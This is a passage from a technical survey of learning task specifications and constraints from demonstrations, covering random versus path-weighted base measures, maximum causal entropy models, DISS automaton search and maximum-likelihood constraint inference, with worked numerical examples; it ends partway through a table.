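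Chance events need extra bits, which act as coin flips. *A Model Counter's Guide to Probabilistic Systems* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Rabe and Seshia, 2019) shows how to build any rational probability from fair coins. Three coins, read as a binary number, give a value from 0 to 7. Discarding 5, 6 and 7 leaves five equally likely values, so an event that happens only when the value is 0 has probability 1/5.

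The draught in the corridor pushes the agent right with probability 1/5, which three coins per step can represent. Each step then has ten valid combinations of the agent's choice and the coins. The agent moves right in six of them, two in which the draught blows and four in which it does not but the agent chooses right. Three steps give 1,000 valid strings, of which 360 reach yellow and 504 avoid red. The sizes are therefore 0.360 and 0.504, the same as summing the trajectories' probabilities (own calculation).

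Bacchiani computes satisfaction probabilities exactly by another method, formula progression. After each step, the program rewrites the formula as whatever remains to be satisfied, and tracks the probability of each combination of state and remaining formula. For "reach yellow", the remaining formula is either the original goal or nothing. With four cells, the program therefore tracks at most eight combinations, however long the episode is (own observation). Bacchiani uses the method to audit trained policies, but it works equally well for a policy that chooses actions at random.

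### Two meanings of "random"

An agent can choose at random at each step, or it can choose at random among complete paths. Suppose an agent reaches a fork. The left branch is a single path. The right branch leads to a second junction, where three paths r1, r2 and r3 begin. With a random choice at each step, the left path has probability 1/2 and each path on the right has probability 1/6. With equal weight per path, all four have probability 1/4. Now compare two specifications (own example):

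| Specification | Size with a random choice at each step | Size with equal weight per path |
|---|---|---|
| P = {left, r3} | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Q = {r1, r2, r3} | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The path r3 satisfies both P and Q. One demonstration of r3 favours Q by 4 to 3 if the agent chooses at random at each step, but favours P by 3 to 2 if every path has equal weight. After five such demonstrations, the odds are about 4 to 1 for Q under the first measure and 7.6 to 1 for P under the second.

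Ziebart and colleagues argue for giving each path equal weight. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, but a model that chooses at each junction gives one a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. They call this label bias, a term from work on labelling sequences, and note that the probabilities change for the return trip from B to A.

The order of P and Q can also change on a return trip. Suppose the four paths meet at their far end and the agent starts from there. It now chooses among all four paths at its first step, so choosing at random gives each a probability of 1/4. The learner would favour Q when someone demonstrates r3 in one direction and P when they demonstrate it in the other (own example).

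Ziebart and colleagues also tested the two approaches on 7,403 taxi trips in Pittsburgh held out from training. The model of complete paths gave the drivers' routes an average log probability of −6.85, compared with −7.91 for the model of choices at each junction. On 53% of trips, its most likely route matched at least 90% of the distance driven, compared with 50% of trips for the junction model. But both models had learned which roads the drivers preferred, so the result does not show which weighting is better for an agent with no preferences.

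Weighting each path equally also has a drawback, because the result depends on how finely the routes are divided. If r1, r2 and r3 differ only in which side of a lamp post the agent passes, counting them separately gives the right branch three times the weight of the left. Choosing randomly at each step avoids this problem when the routes divide after the fork, but not when all four options are available at the fork (own observation).

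In a deterministic world, the two meanings coincide if and only if the product of the numbers of actions available along a trajectory is the same for every trajectory. This holds if all episodes have the same length and every state has the same number of actions. Both conditions hold in the corridor without a draught, where every trajectory has three moves with two available actions each, and so has a probability of 1/8. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also assume a fixed length and the same actions in every state, so the distinction does not affect their experiment.

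Choosing randomly at each step and giving every path equal weight can produce different sizes when some actions are unavailable in some states. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia mention disabling the move to the right at the right-hand edge of a grid. If we disable all moves into the walls of the corridor, five trajectories remain. "Never red" then has size 3/8 with a random choice at each step and 2/5 with equal weight per path, while "reach yellow" has sizes 1/4 and 1/5. A demonstration that fits both specifications favours "reach yellow" by 1.5 to 1 under the first weighting and by 2 to 1 under the second (own calculation).

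The maximum-entropy derivation supports equal weight per path in such a world, because its weights w(x) come from the dynamics alone and equal 1 for every feasible trajectory when the world is deterministic. Simulating an agent that chooses uniformly among the available actions would therefore give a different size from the derivation's (own observation).

### Why use an agent that nobody resembles?

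The likelihood uses a random agent as a reference point, although people do not demonstrate tasks by acting at random. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia report how much more probable each specification makes the demonstrations than "true" does, where "true" is the specification that allows everything. In their model, an agent following "true" acts uniformly at random. The random-action probability of S is therefore how often the model predicts that someone with no requirement would satisfy S.

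Kasenberg and Scheutz similarly assume that the demonstrator acted at random after the recording ended. They say this is probably incorrect, but prefer it to assuming that the demonstrator kept trying to satisfy the formula, which would make every formula look better than the evidence warrants.

This defence of the measure only partly succeeds. Because m(x) cancels, it does not matter that a random agent would almost never take the demonstrated route. But the sizes of the specifications remain, and they make ordinary competence look like obedience to a rule.

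For example, someone who walks directly to a tile ten steps away never visits the same tile twice. On an open grid, only 44,100 of the 1,048,576 possible ten-step walks, or about 4.2%, avoid revisiting a tile. A single demonstration therefore favours "never revisit a tile" over no rule at all by about 24 to 1, and five demonstrations favour it by more than seven million to one (own calculation). But the person may have had no such rule and only wanted to reach the tile.

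Adding the goal to every candidate reduces the problem. If all the candidates require the agent to reach that tile within ten steps, "never revisit a tile" gains no advantage, because only direct routes arrive in time. With a deadline of twelve steps, a random agent can double back once and still succeed, so the rule regains some of its advantage. Using a competent baseline agent addresses the problem more directly, but the learner must then know what competent behaviour looks like.

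## When the world slips: separating the agent's choices from chance

Random actions are a reasonable reference point when actions alone determine what happens. When chance also plays a part, the maximum-entropy model built on them treats a lucky outcome as something the agent could have chosen, because it spreads probability over whole traces. More accurate sizes would not fix this. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia replaced it with a model in which the agent knows only what has happened so far.

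### An agent that foresees the wind

An agent makes two moves, with two actions available each time. First it takes either a ledge or a road. On the ledge, a gust knocks the agent off for good with probability 1/2. Otherwise, the agent reaches the goal whatever it does next. The road has no gusts but ends in a fork, where one turn leads to the goal and the other does not.

"Reach the goal" has a random-action probability of 1/2. If the demonstrator succeeds 90% of the time, the older model multiplies the probability of every success by 1.8 and of every failure by 0.2. The last column shows what the causal model gives (own example and calculations).

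| Outcome | Reaches the goal | Random actions | Older model | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, right turn | yes | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Road, wrong turn | no | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Ledge, no gust | yes | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Ledge, gust | no | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

In the older model, the agent takes the ledge half the time and meets a gust on 10% of those attempts, although the real rate is 50%. No agent could produce these figures, because taking the ledge half the time allows a success rate of at most 75%.

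The older model reaches 90% by linking the agent's choice to the weather. Suppose each episode's weather is fixed before the agent moves. Under this model, the agent then takes the ledge in 64% of calm episodes and 17% of gusty ones, as if it had seen a forecast. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call such an agent overly optimistic. They add that a model discounting slips will not predict that an agent corrects its course after one.

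### Working backwards from the end

The principle of maximum causal entropy is limited to policies that an agent could follow without seeing the future. Among those with the required success rate, it selects the one whose actions are hardest to predict from the events so far. Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022) explains in *Specifications from Demonstrations* that this choice also minimises the worst-case number of bits needed to describe the agent's behaviour.

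To find the policy, a program starts from the end of the episode and gives each situation a value:

- A complete trace has value θ if it satisfies the specification and 0 if it does not.
- At a chance event, the value is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- At a choice, the value is the soft maximum of the values v₁, v₂ and so on of the available actions, V = ln(exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + ...).

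The agent takes an action of value v with probability exp(v − V). A larger θ makes success more likely, so a binary search can find the θ that gives the required success rate.

In the example, a 90% success rate requires θ = ln 81. The fork has value ln(81 + 1) = ln 82. On the ledge, both second actions lead to the same result, so the value is ln 162 without a gust and ln 2 with one, which average to ln 18. The agent therefore takes the road with probability 82 / (82 + 18) = 0.82 and turns the correct way at the fork with probability 81/82.

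One can also compute the older model backwards, but at chance events it takes the logarithm of the average of exp(v) instead of averaging the values v. The result is never less than the plain average, and it is greater whenever the outcomes differ in value, so the older model overvalues every gamble (own derivation).

Without chance events, the two models agree. Vazquez-Chanlatte shows that the size principle holds again in this case, and that it holds approximately whenever a sequence of actions almost determines the trace.

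The backward calculation would be slow if the program stored every possible history separately. Ten steps, each with four possible actions and a possible slip, give about a billion complete histories (own calculation). Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia therefore use binary decision diagrams, as the older work did. In their experiment, no diagram had more than 1,913 nodes or took more than two seconds to build.

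### Specifications of equal size

Under any policy, the probability of a demonstration is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and of the chance events. The probabilities of the chance events are the same under every specification, so they cancel when we compare specifications, leaving only those of the agent's choices.

Dividing the causal column by the random one compares "reach the goal" with "anything goes", under which the agent acts at random. The ratio is 3.24 for the right turn on the road and 0.36 for the ledge, with or without a gust. So an agent that reaches the goal by the ledge gives evidence against the hypothesis that reaching the goal was the task, because an agent that cared about the goal would probably have taken the road. The older model gives a ratio of 1.8 for both successful routes.

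The random-action probability therefore no longer determines the likelihood. When the demonstrator takes the road and turns the right way, the older model gives "take the road" and "reach the goal" the same likelihood, because both have size 1/2. The causal model gives "reach the goal" a likelihood of 0.81 and "take the road" 0.45, because an agent that only had to take the road would turn at random at the fork.

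The two models can rank specifications differently even when one contains the other. "Reach the goal or be blown off the ledge" contains "reach the goal" and has size 3/4. When a demonstrator takes the ledge and meets no gust, the older model favours the smaller set by 1.5 to 1, whereas the causal model favours the larger one by 3.3 to 1, again with a 90% success rate (own calculation). The causal model favours the larger set because taking the ledge makes more sense if falling off is acceptable.

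Vazquez-Chanlatte describes this as a balance. Removing traces from a specification can make the demonstrated actions look like the only good moves, while adding traces can make them look less risky. The older search could skip every candidate that contained a smaller one fitting the same demonstrations, but this shortcut does not work under the causal model.

The change also affects the four-cell corridor with the draught. Suppose the demonstrator chooses right three times and the learner assumes that demonstrators always succeed. The likelihoods are then as follows (own calculations).

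| Specification | Older model | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| A: never red | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| B: reach yellow | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| C: finish on a coloured cell | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The older model ranks B first, and the causal model ranks C first. Several trajectories that satisfy C finish on red, and they all add to C's size. But an agent can't rely on finishing there, because the draught may push it away on the last move. The only sure way to finish on a coloured cell is to choose right every time, which is what the demonstrator did.

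This result depends heavily on assuming perfect success. Even a draught that blew once in a thousand steps would leave C with a likelihood of 1, because only one policy would be certain to succeed. With no draught, four trajectories satisfy C and its likelihood falls to 1/4. A learner that sees three successes out of three should therefore not set the success rate to exactly 1.

### A failed demonstration

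Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared the two models on a single trace in which an agent tries to reach a yellow tile without touching red but fails because wind pushes it off course. They used episodes of 15 steps and a slip probability of 1/32. They fixed the success rate at 0.9, whereas estimating it from the data would have given zero.

Relative to "anything goes" (no task at all), which scores 0, the older model gave log likelihoods of −2.83 for "avoid red", −3.16 for "reach yellow" and −3.17 for the true task, which combines them. So it ranked "anything goes" first and the true task last. The causal model gave the true task more than three times the relative likelihood of any of the other three.

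The older formula explains this ranking. For a failed trace, it multiplies the random-action probability by (1 − q) / (1 − m(S)), where q is the success rate. This factor is smallest for the smallest specification, so the strictest of the tasks that the trace fails ranks last. The factor cannot be less than 0.1 here, so its natural logarithm cannot be less than −2.30. The published scores are lower, so they are probably base-2 logarithms, which would correspond to sizes of about 0.29, 0.11 and 0.10 (own calculation).

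In the causal model, the slips cancel out, leaving the agent's intended moves as evidence. A person watching would probably reason the same way, since someone who keeps steering towards yellow and away from red shows what they want, even if the wind blows them off course. But the comparison uses only one trace, chosen to illustrate the fault.

### Eight specifications and six demonstrations

The main experiment used the recharging task again, now with a limit of ten steps and a 1/32 chance of slipping to the left. Five of the six demonstrations satisfied the whole task. In the other, the agent kept slipping and ran out of time before it could dry off. The learner did not know which demonstration had failed. For each specification, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia set the success rate to the fraction of demonstrations that satisfied it.

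| Specification | Relative log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Anything goes | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The true task ranked first, 12 ahead of the runner-up, despite the failed demonstration. The three separate scores add up to −27, but the combination scores 27.

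With success rates estimated this way, the older model could not produce negative scores, because it scores each specification by a divergence, which is never below zero. In the causal model, however, a specification can make the demonstrations less probable than random behaviour does. An agent that only has to avoid lava has no reason to go near it, and a slip could carry it in. If the demonstrators passed close to lava on the way to a yellow tile, those moves would be pointless risks under "avoid lava" alone. Similarly, an agent whose only rule is not to recharge while wet could stay away from the yellow tiles.

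Requiring the agent to recharge gives it a reason to make the trip, and the other two rules can then explain the route it takes. Adding "recharge" raises the score by 26 when the agent must already avoid lava, and by 29 when both other rules are present. Adding "avoid lava" lowers the score by 22 on its own, but raises it by 12 when the other two rules are present (own calculations and interpretation).

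A learner that tested each rule separately and kept those with positive scores would therefore find "recharge" and miss the rest. Cuellar and colleagues test object-placement rules one by one, which is easier to justify when a rule does not have to explain a risk taken to satisfy another rule.

The pair "avoid lava and recharge" also scores slightly lower than "recharge" alone, although it is the smaller set. If the failed route stayed out of the lava, both specifications fit the same demonstrations, and no fixed base measure could have produced this ranking.

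The experiment shows that the likelihood can pick out the right task from a short list that contains it, but not how to draw up the list. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia name this as an open question. They also consider good priors essential for avoiding overfitting or for learning from only one or two demonstrations, but largely left the choice of prior unaddressed. They warn that a prior can make the search harder by overwhelming useful structure in the likelihood.

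### Searching through the routes not taken

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues addressed both problems in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021). Their method, DISS, can search among all deterministic finite automata over a given set of labels. Such an automaton reads a sequence one label at a time, moves between a finite number of states, and accepts the sequence if it ends in an accepting state. There are infinitely many such automata, so a learner cannot score them all.

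The prior favours automata that are short to write down. DISS looks for a low value of

U = description length − weight × ln P(D | S),

where P(D | S) is the causal likelihood. Description length is not a measure on traces. One automaton with a single state accepts every sequence and another accepts none, so both are very short, but their sizes under any base measure are 1 and 0 (own example). The length works against contrived sets, such as "powers of two except 4 and 32" in the number game, while the likelihood judges how well the accepted behaviours explain the demonstrations.

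The balance between the two is a choice. The 2021 experiments gave them equal weight, whereas Vazquez-Chanlatte's 2022 thesis multiplied the description length by 1/50. An automaton ten units longer is about 22,000 times less probable a priori under the first setting, but only 1.2 times less probable under the second (own calculation).

DISS finds candidates by looking for routes that the demonstrator surprisingly did not take. In the main example, a robot slips into water, visits a drying tile and then heads for a recharge tile. Suppose the current candidate is "avoid lava and recharge". An agent with this task would probably go straight from the water to the recharge tile, so the detour is surprising. DISS provisionally labels the direct route unacceptable and uses a separate program to find short automata that agree with all the labels so far. The next candidate has to reject that route,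 which steers the search towards the drying rule.

If a demonstrator walks near a ledge, DISS may also label a route that recovers after a slip as acceptable, which makes the walk look less reckless. The gradient of −ln P(D | S) shows where on the demonstrated route a change would help most, and in which direction. Because the labels are guesses, DISS uses simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. It also periodically returns to one of the best candidates found.

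On an 8 × 8 grid where the robot had a 1/32 chance of being blown downwards, DISS started with the rules that the robot must recharge and avoid lava. It learned from one incomplete demonstration that the robot must also dry off before recharging. DISS found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds, and the whole run took 353 seconds, compared with 820 for listing automata in order of length. When DISS had to learn the whole task from two complete demonstrations, the difference was smaller, at 542 seconds compared with 617.

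The automata it found did not match the true task exactly. Many of the mismatches involved sequences that made no practical difference on this grid within 15 steps, and some rival automata had the same score.

DISS also avoided estimating a success rate from one or two demonstrations by setting θ to 10 for every task. The results were nearly identical when it aimed for a success rate of 80% instead. With a fixed θ, the sudden jump in the corridor also disappears, because a one-in-a-thousand draught changes the values only slightly (own observation).

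### Successors to 2026

Later work mostly kept the preference for short descriptions but changed what the descriptions consist of. In *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022) represented a task as several automata that must all accept, and combined this with DISS. They argue that a single large automaton hides the subtasks and biases the learner against them. To give my own example, three two-state rules need six states in total as separate automata but may need eight as a single automaton, so the prior probability of the same set of traces can depend on which format is used.

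Their method lists decompositions that are Pareto-optimal, meaning roughly that shrinking one automaton would require enlarging another. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) instead prioritises decompositions with smaller state spaces. It learns from labelled examples, so it concerns only the part of the search that turns labels into automata.

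Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L*LM*, let a language model supply some of the labels. They gave Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct a written description of the task and asked whether a sequence of colours was acceptable, to which it could answer yes, no or unsure. DISS then scored the resulting automata with the same combination of description length and causal likelihood. With the language model's answers, the search often reached a score as good as the true automaton's within the allotted rounds, which it did not do without them. It still needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations, even when the description contained every rule.

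Letting the model say it was unsure improved the results, because otherwise it tended to invent answers. The learner chose the sequences that the model classified, so this is weak sampling, which does not favour smaller sets (own observation).

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, keep the causal model of the agent but do not use a likelihood score. A reward machine is an automaton that gives rewards as it reads labels. They assume the learner knows the agent's action probabilities after every label history up to a certain length. If the agent behaves differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must lead to different states of the machine. A logic solver then finds the machine with the fewest states that satisfies all these constraints.

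With sufficiently long histories, this provably recovers the true machine, up to differences that do not affect the agent's behaviour in that environment. The number of states matters only when choosing between machines that explain the behaviour equally well. But a few demonstrations give only rough estimates of the action probabilities, and Shehab and colleagues left the effect of such errors to future work. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) studies how to infer these machines from recorded states.

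## Measuring what a constraint rules out for a competent agent

A learner often knows an agent's goal but not the restrictions on how the agent may pursue it. For example, it may know that a delivery robot is trying to arrive quickly, but not which floors the robot has to avoid. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the demonstrations with nominal behaviour, which is what a competent agent with the same goal would do without the extra restrictions. Such an agent rarely revisits a tile even without a rule against it, so seeing a person walk straight to their destination provides little evidence for the rule "never revisit a tile".

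### From a known goal to a missing constraint

A constraint here is a state, an action or a feature of the environment that the agent must avoid. The corresponding specification is the set of traces that avoid it. In a deterministic world, Scobee and Sastry model nominal behaviour with the maximum-entropy distribution

m(x) = exp(βR(x)) / Z,

where R(x) is the known reward of trace x, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β describes how efficient the agent is. With a large β, the agent almost always takes the best trace. With β = 0, all feasible traces are equally probable, which gives the random-action probability when every trace offers the same number of choices.

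Let r(C) be the total nominal probability of the traces that violate a constraint C. Imposing C removes those traces and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The specification therefore has size 1 − r(C) when nominal behaviour is the base measure. By the size principle, n demonstrations that all satisfy C have a likelihood proportional to 1 / (1 − r(C))ⁿ. The most likely constraint is the one that removes the most nominal probability without excluding any demonstration. Low-cost behaviour counts for more, as it does in Zandonati and colleagues' robot planner.

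### A shortcut and a storeroom

A robot starts in a hall with four exits, and an episode lasts six moves. One exit leads across a tiled cell to a charger in two moves. Another leads to the charger by a four-move detour. The other two lead into a storeroom, where the robot stays until the episode ends. The robot loses a point for every move until it reaches the charger, so the rewards are −2, −4 and −6. The table compares a robot that picks an exit at random with a competent one (own example and calculations).

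| Route | Random exit | Competent robot, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Across the tile | 0.25 | 0.853 |
| Detour | 0.25 | 0.115 |
| Into the storeroom, by either exit | 0.50 | 0.031 |

The demonstrator takes the detour, which fits both "never enter the tile" and "never enter the storeroom". Under the random baseline, each demonstration multiplies the likelihood by 2 for the storeroom rule and by 1.33 for the tile rule. Under the competent baseline, the factors are 1.03 for the storeroom rule and 6.8 for the tile rule. After three demonstrations, the likelihood ratio is 3.4 to 1 in favour of the storeroom rule under the random baseline, but 288 to 1 in favour of the tile rule under the competent baseline.

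A robot that wants to reach the charger has little reason to enter the storeroom, so staying out is weak evidence of a rule. Passing up a route half as long is stronger evidence. The tile rule excludes more than the storeroom rule once β exceeds about 0.17. A robot at that threshold isn't very competent, since it would take the shortcut only 37% of the time if unrestricted.

### Adding constraints one at a time

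Scobee and Sastry start with constraints on single states, actions or features and combine them gradually to avoid forbidding everything that the demonstrations do not contain.

For each candidate constraint, the program must compute the share of nominal traces that violate it at least once. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm instead gives the expected number of visits per trace. If half the traces cross a cell four times and the rest never do, the expected number is 2 but the share is 0.5 (own example). Scobee and Sastry changed the calculation so that each trace counts at most once.

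The program adds the candidate that removes the most probability without excluding a demonstration. It then recalculates the agent's behaviour under the constraints chosen so far and repeats the search. Finding the best combination directly is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which asks for a fixed number of sets that together cover as much weight as possible. That problem is NP-hard, but the greedy method comes with a guarantee. After i rounds, it has removed at least

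1 − ((i − 1) / i)ⁱ

of the probability that the best combination of i constraints would remove. This fraction is 75% for two constraints and about 70% for three, and it never falls below 63%.

The guarantee is much weaker for the likelihood. Suppose the best pair of constraints removes 99% of the nominal probability and the greedy pair removes only 74.25%, the minimum the guarantee allows. The best pair then makes each demonstration 100 times as probable as before, and the greedy pair less than four times (own calculation).

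The program stops when adding another constraint would reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrations and the model by no more than a chosen threshold. Because the constraint allows every demonstration, the reduction is −ln(1 − s), where s is the share of the remaining probability that the constraint removes. With a threshold of 0.1, the program therefore accepts any constraint that removes more than about 9.5% of the remaining probability, however many demonstrations there are (own derivation).

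With few demonstrations, this rule can let in false constraints. In the hall, the storeroom rule at first removes only 3% of the probability, but after the learner adds the tile rule, the storeroom rule would remove 21% of what remains, which is enough to pass the threshold. If the tile is the only cell the robot must avoid, there is a 49% chance that three demonstrations all miss the storeroom and the learner adds a false constraint. With 20 demonstrations, the chance is below 1% (own calculation).

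### A simulated grid and sixteen walkers

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a 9 × 9 grid where an agent could move in eight directions. The agent had to travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and its reward favoured short routes. The true environment restricted some states, some actions and one of two coloured features. Given 100 simulated demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the program selected constraints of all three kinds that matched true ones.

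It did not find the constraint against moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would hardly ever make that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising. Against a random-action baseline, the same absence would be evidence for the constraint. An agent choosing among eight directions at random avoids up-left for ten moves only 26% of the time, so each ten-move demonstration without it would favour the constraint by 3.8 to 1 (own calculation).

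The researchers also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging results over ten sets of simulated demonstrations for each setting. False constraints were more common with lower thresholds and fewer demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the demonstrations closely even though many of its constraints were false.

In the second experiment, 16 volunteers walked to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into cells one foot square. They learned a distance-based reward for walking from recordings made without the obstacle. The program then looked only for forbidden cells.

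The method detected an obstacle in the middle of the floor but also marked three cells outside it. It left some of the obstacle's cells unmarked because the cells already marked made people unlikely to reach them. A lower threshold might have filled these gaps but added more false constraints. A map of inferred constraints can therefore predict where people walk without showing everything they avoid.

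Recording behaviour before a restriction appears is a good way to obtain the nominal model, but it isn't always possible. Scobee and Sastry also allow a generic model, such as one of a car that could travel at 500 km/h and a driver who wants to arrive quickly. The inferred constraints then include both speed limits and engine limits, and the method does not distinguish between them.

### Wrong goals and wrong assumptions about efficiency

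Scobee and Sastry treat the reward as given and assume it already reflects the correct β. An error in the reward or in β can look like evidence about constraints. Suppose the robot in the hall may go anywhere, but the detour has a smoother floor, worth three points to it. It then takes the detour 72% of the time, so three demonstrations are all detours 38% of the time. A learner that does not know about the floor treats three detours as 317-to-1 evidence for the tile rule over no rule (own calculations here and in the next two paragraphs). A single trip across the tile would refute the rule, but the robot may never make one if smooth floors are worth enough to it.

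The opposite mistake can hide a real constraint. Suppose the robot must avoid the tile and the floor does not affect its reward, but the learner assumes the smoother floor is worth ten points. The learner then expects the detour almost every time, so the tile rule removes only 0.03% of the probability. The rule never passes the threshold of 0.1, even after a thousand demonstrations.

A wrong β has similar effects. A careless robot with β = 0.5 and no restrictions takes the detour 22% of the time. With the correct β, one detour favours the tile rule by 2.6 to 1, but a learner that assumes β = 2 calculates 54 to 1. A learner that assumes a β below 0.17 wrongly ranks the storeroom rule first.

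Reward inference has the same kind of sensitivity. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of a person can cause large errors in the inferred reward. In its experiments, however, the inferred reward consistently improved as the model came closer to actual behaviour.

The nominal model also includes the dynamics. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* describes an experiment with two simulated cars that had to avoid the same round obstacle. One could change its speed and direction about twice as sharply as the other. The learner was given roughly 200 demonstrations for each car and inferred a larger forbidden region for the less agile one, which has to start turning away sooner. A more agile car would be needlessly cautious if it had to avoid the same region.

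### Chance events and uncertainty about the constraints

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the method to worlds with chance events, using the causal model of an agent that cannot foresee them. Their constraints forbid any action that would lead to a dangerous state with more than a certain probability. For each candidate constraint, they calculate

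F = exp(V with the constraint − V without it),

where V is the soft value of the starting state. The constraint with the smallest F wins, provided that it allows every demonstration. Without chance events, F is the probability that a nominal agent respects the constraint, so it equals 1 − r(C) (own derivation). With chance events, the calculation averages ln F over the possible outcomes at each step.

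The test used a grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, where each move had a 10% chance of going in another direction. The agent could not take an action with more than a 25% chance of entering a dangerous cell. This ruled out deliberately stepping into such a cell but allowed the agent to walk beside it, since the chance of slipping into any particular neighbouring cell was only 1.4% (own calculation). The first five constraints the program selected were correct, but the sixth was false and lay at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered.

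*Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) applied the method to continuous systems by approximating them with a finite table of states. It used a pendulum to test how the settings of this approximation affect accuracy. These settings are another choice to make when specifying the nominal model.

*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) infers a probability distribution over constraints. Unlike a greedy list of constraints, this distribution shows how certain each one is, and a learner can use it to decide what to ask for next. The method can use partial traces and imperfect demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* uses several possible constraints drawn from a posterior to choose its demonstrations.

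In the hall example, suppose the four possibilities are no rule, the tile rule, the storeroom rule and both rules, with equal priors. After three detours, the probability that the robot must avoid the tile is 99.8%, but the probability that it must avoid the storeroom is only 67% (own calculation). The greedy program would list both rules, whereas the distribution shows that the tile rule is much more certain. These probabilities depend on the assumed reward and β, so a posterior over constraints alone can assign high probability to a wrong constraint.

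### Learning the goal together with the constraints

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that most methods take the reward as known, rather than infer it along with the constraints, because many combinations of rewards and constraints can fit the same demonstrations. In their example, the shortest route earns 10 points and the next shortest earns 9, but the expert always takes the longer one. This could be because a state on the shortest route is off limits or because entering it carries a penalty of more than one point.

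The two explanations lead to different behaviour in new environments. Suppose the penalty is 1.5 points and the longer route earns only 8 points in a new environment. An agent that learned the penalty takes the shortest route for a net 8.5 points, while an agent that learned the constraint still avoids that route. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that correcting the reward takes fewer samples than inferring constraints, but the corrected reward may not keep an agent safe in a new environment.

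Demonstrators with different goals can help separate the two explanations, because their preferences vary while the constraints stay the same. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tested this on small grids with ten demonstrations from an agent that liked grass and ten from one that liked rocks. Both had to avoid water. Their program, MOCI, repeatedly groups the demonstrations, estimates each group's reward and adds shared constraints.

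On a 5 × 5 grid, MOCI had a mean squared error of 0.027 in the inferred constraints, compared with 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method with a fixed reward. If each cell is counted as either right or wrong, that is less than one wrong cell compared with about six (own calculation). Most of the improvement may come from estimating the reward instead of fixing it. In a separate test over 50 sets of demonstrations, MOCI had an error of 0.0267 with one reward and 0.0233 with two, a difference smaller than the variation in the results.

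MOCI still marked some harmless cells that neither agent had visited. It also gave water a negative reward while forbidding it, so part of the ambiguity between dislike and prohibition remained.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) does not estimate the demonstrators' rewards. It starts from several policies known to be safe and keeps a new policy within mixtures of their average behaviour. It therefore needs no nominal model, but the learner cannot use a surprising detour as evidence of a constraint.

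Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) rely more heavily on such detours in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Their program learns the dynamics from demonstrations, makes small changes to the demonstrated actions and predicts the results. If a changed trace would earn more reward, the program treats it as probably violating a constraint. They prove that it must violate one if the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and the dynamics and future rewards are correct. Perfect optimality corresponds to a very large β, at which a single unexplained detour almost proves that there is a constraint (own observation).

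In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method that also used data from potentially unsafe behaviour. Zhang and colleagues still need to know the reward, which they list as a limitation. Another of their tests suggests that accuracy depends on how close to optimal the demonstration is. Given the form of the constraint and one demonstration per robot, they estimated where a forbidden region began for two simulated robots. The true boundary was at −3.0 for both. They estimated it at −2.98 for one robot but −2.05 for the other, whose demonstration met the conditions for optimal behaviour less closely.

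## When different trajectories count as one

Models of nominal behaviour, like models of random actions, give weight to individual trajectories. But many trajectories differ only in details that nobody would mention when describing a task. For example, someone might pass a table with ten centimetres to spare or eleven, or pause for one or two frames of the recording. Counting each variant separately gives extra weight to routes with many variants, like the branch with the lamp post.

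### Merging and recounting

A learner can group trajectories into classes so that each trajectory belongs to exactly one class. For example, it can group trajectories together if their labels are the same once repeats are removed. It then has to choose a weight for each class.

One option is to give each class the total weight of its trajectories. If a specification respects the grouping, meaning that it allows either all or none of each class, its size stays the same because the learner adds the same weights in a different order. This merging can reduce computation, but it cannot change which specification the learner chooses.

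The other option is to weight every class equally, which creates a new base measure and can change the order. The next table merges repeated labels in the four-cell corridor, including the label of the start cell (own calculations throughout this subsection).

| Labels after merging | Moves | A: never red | B: reach yellow | C: finish on colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, red | left, left, left; right, left, left | no | no | yes |
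| none, red, none | left, left, right; left, right, right | no | no | no |
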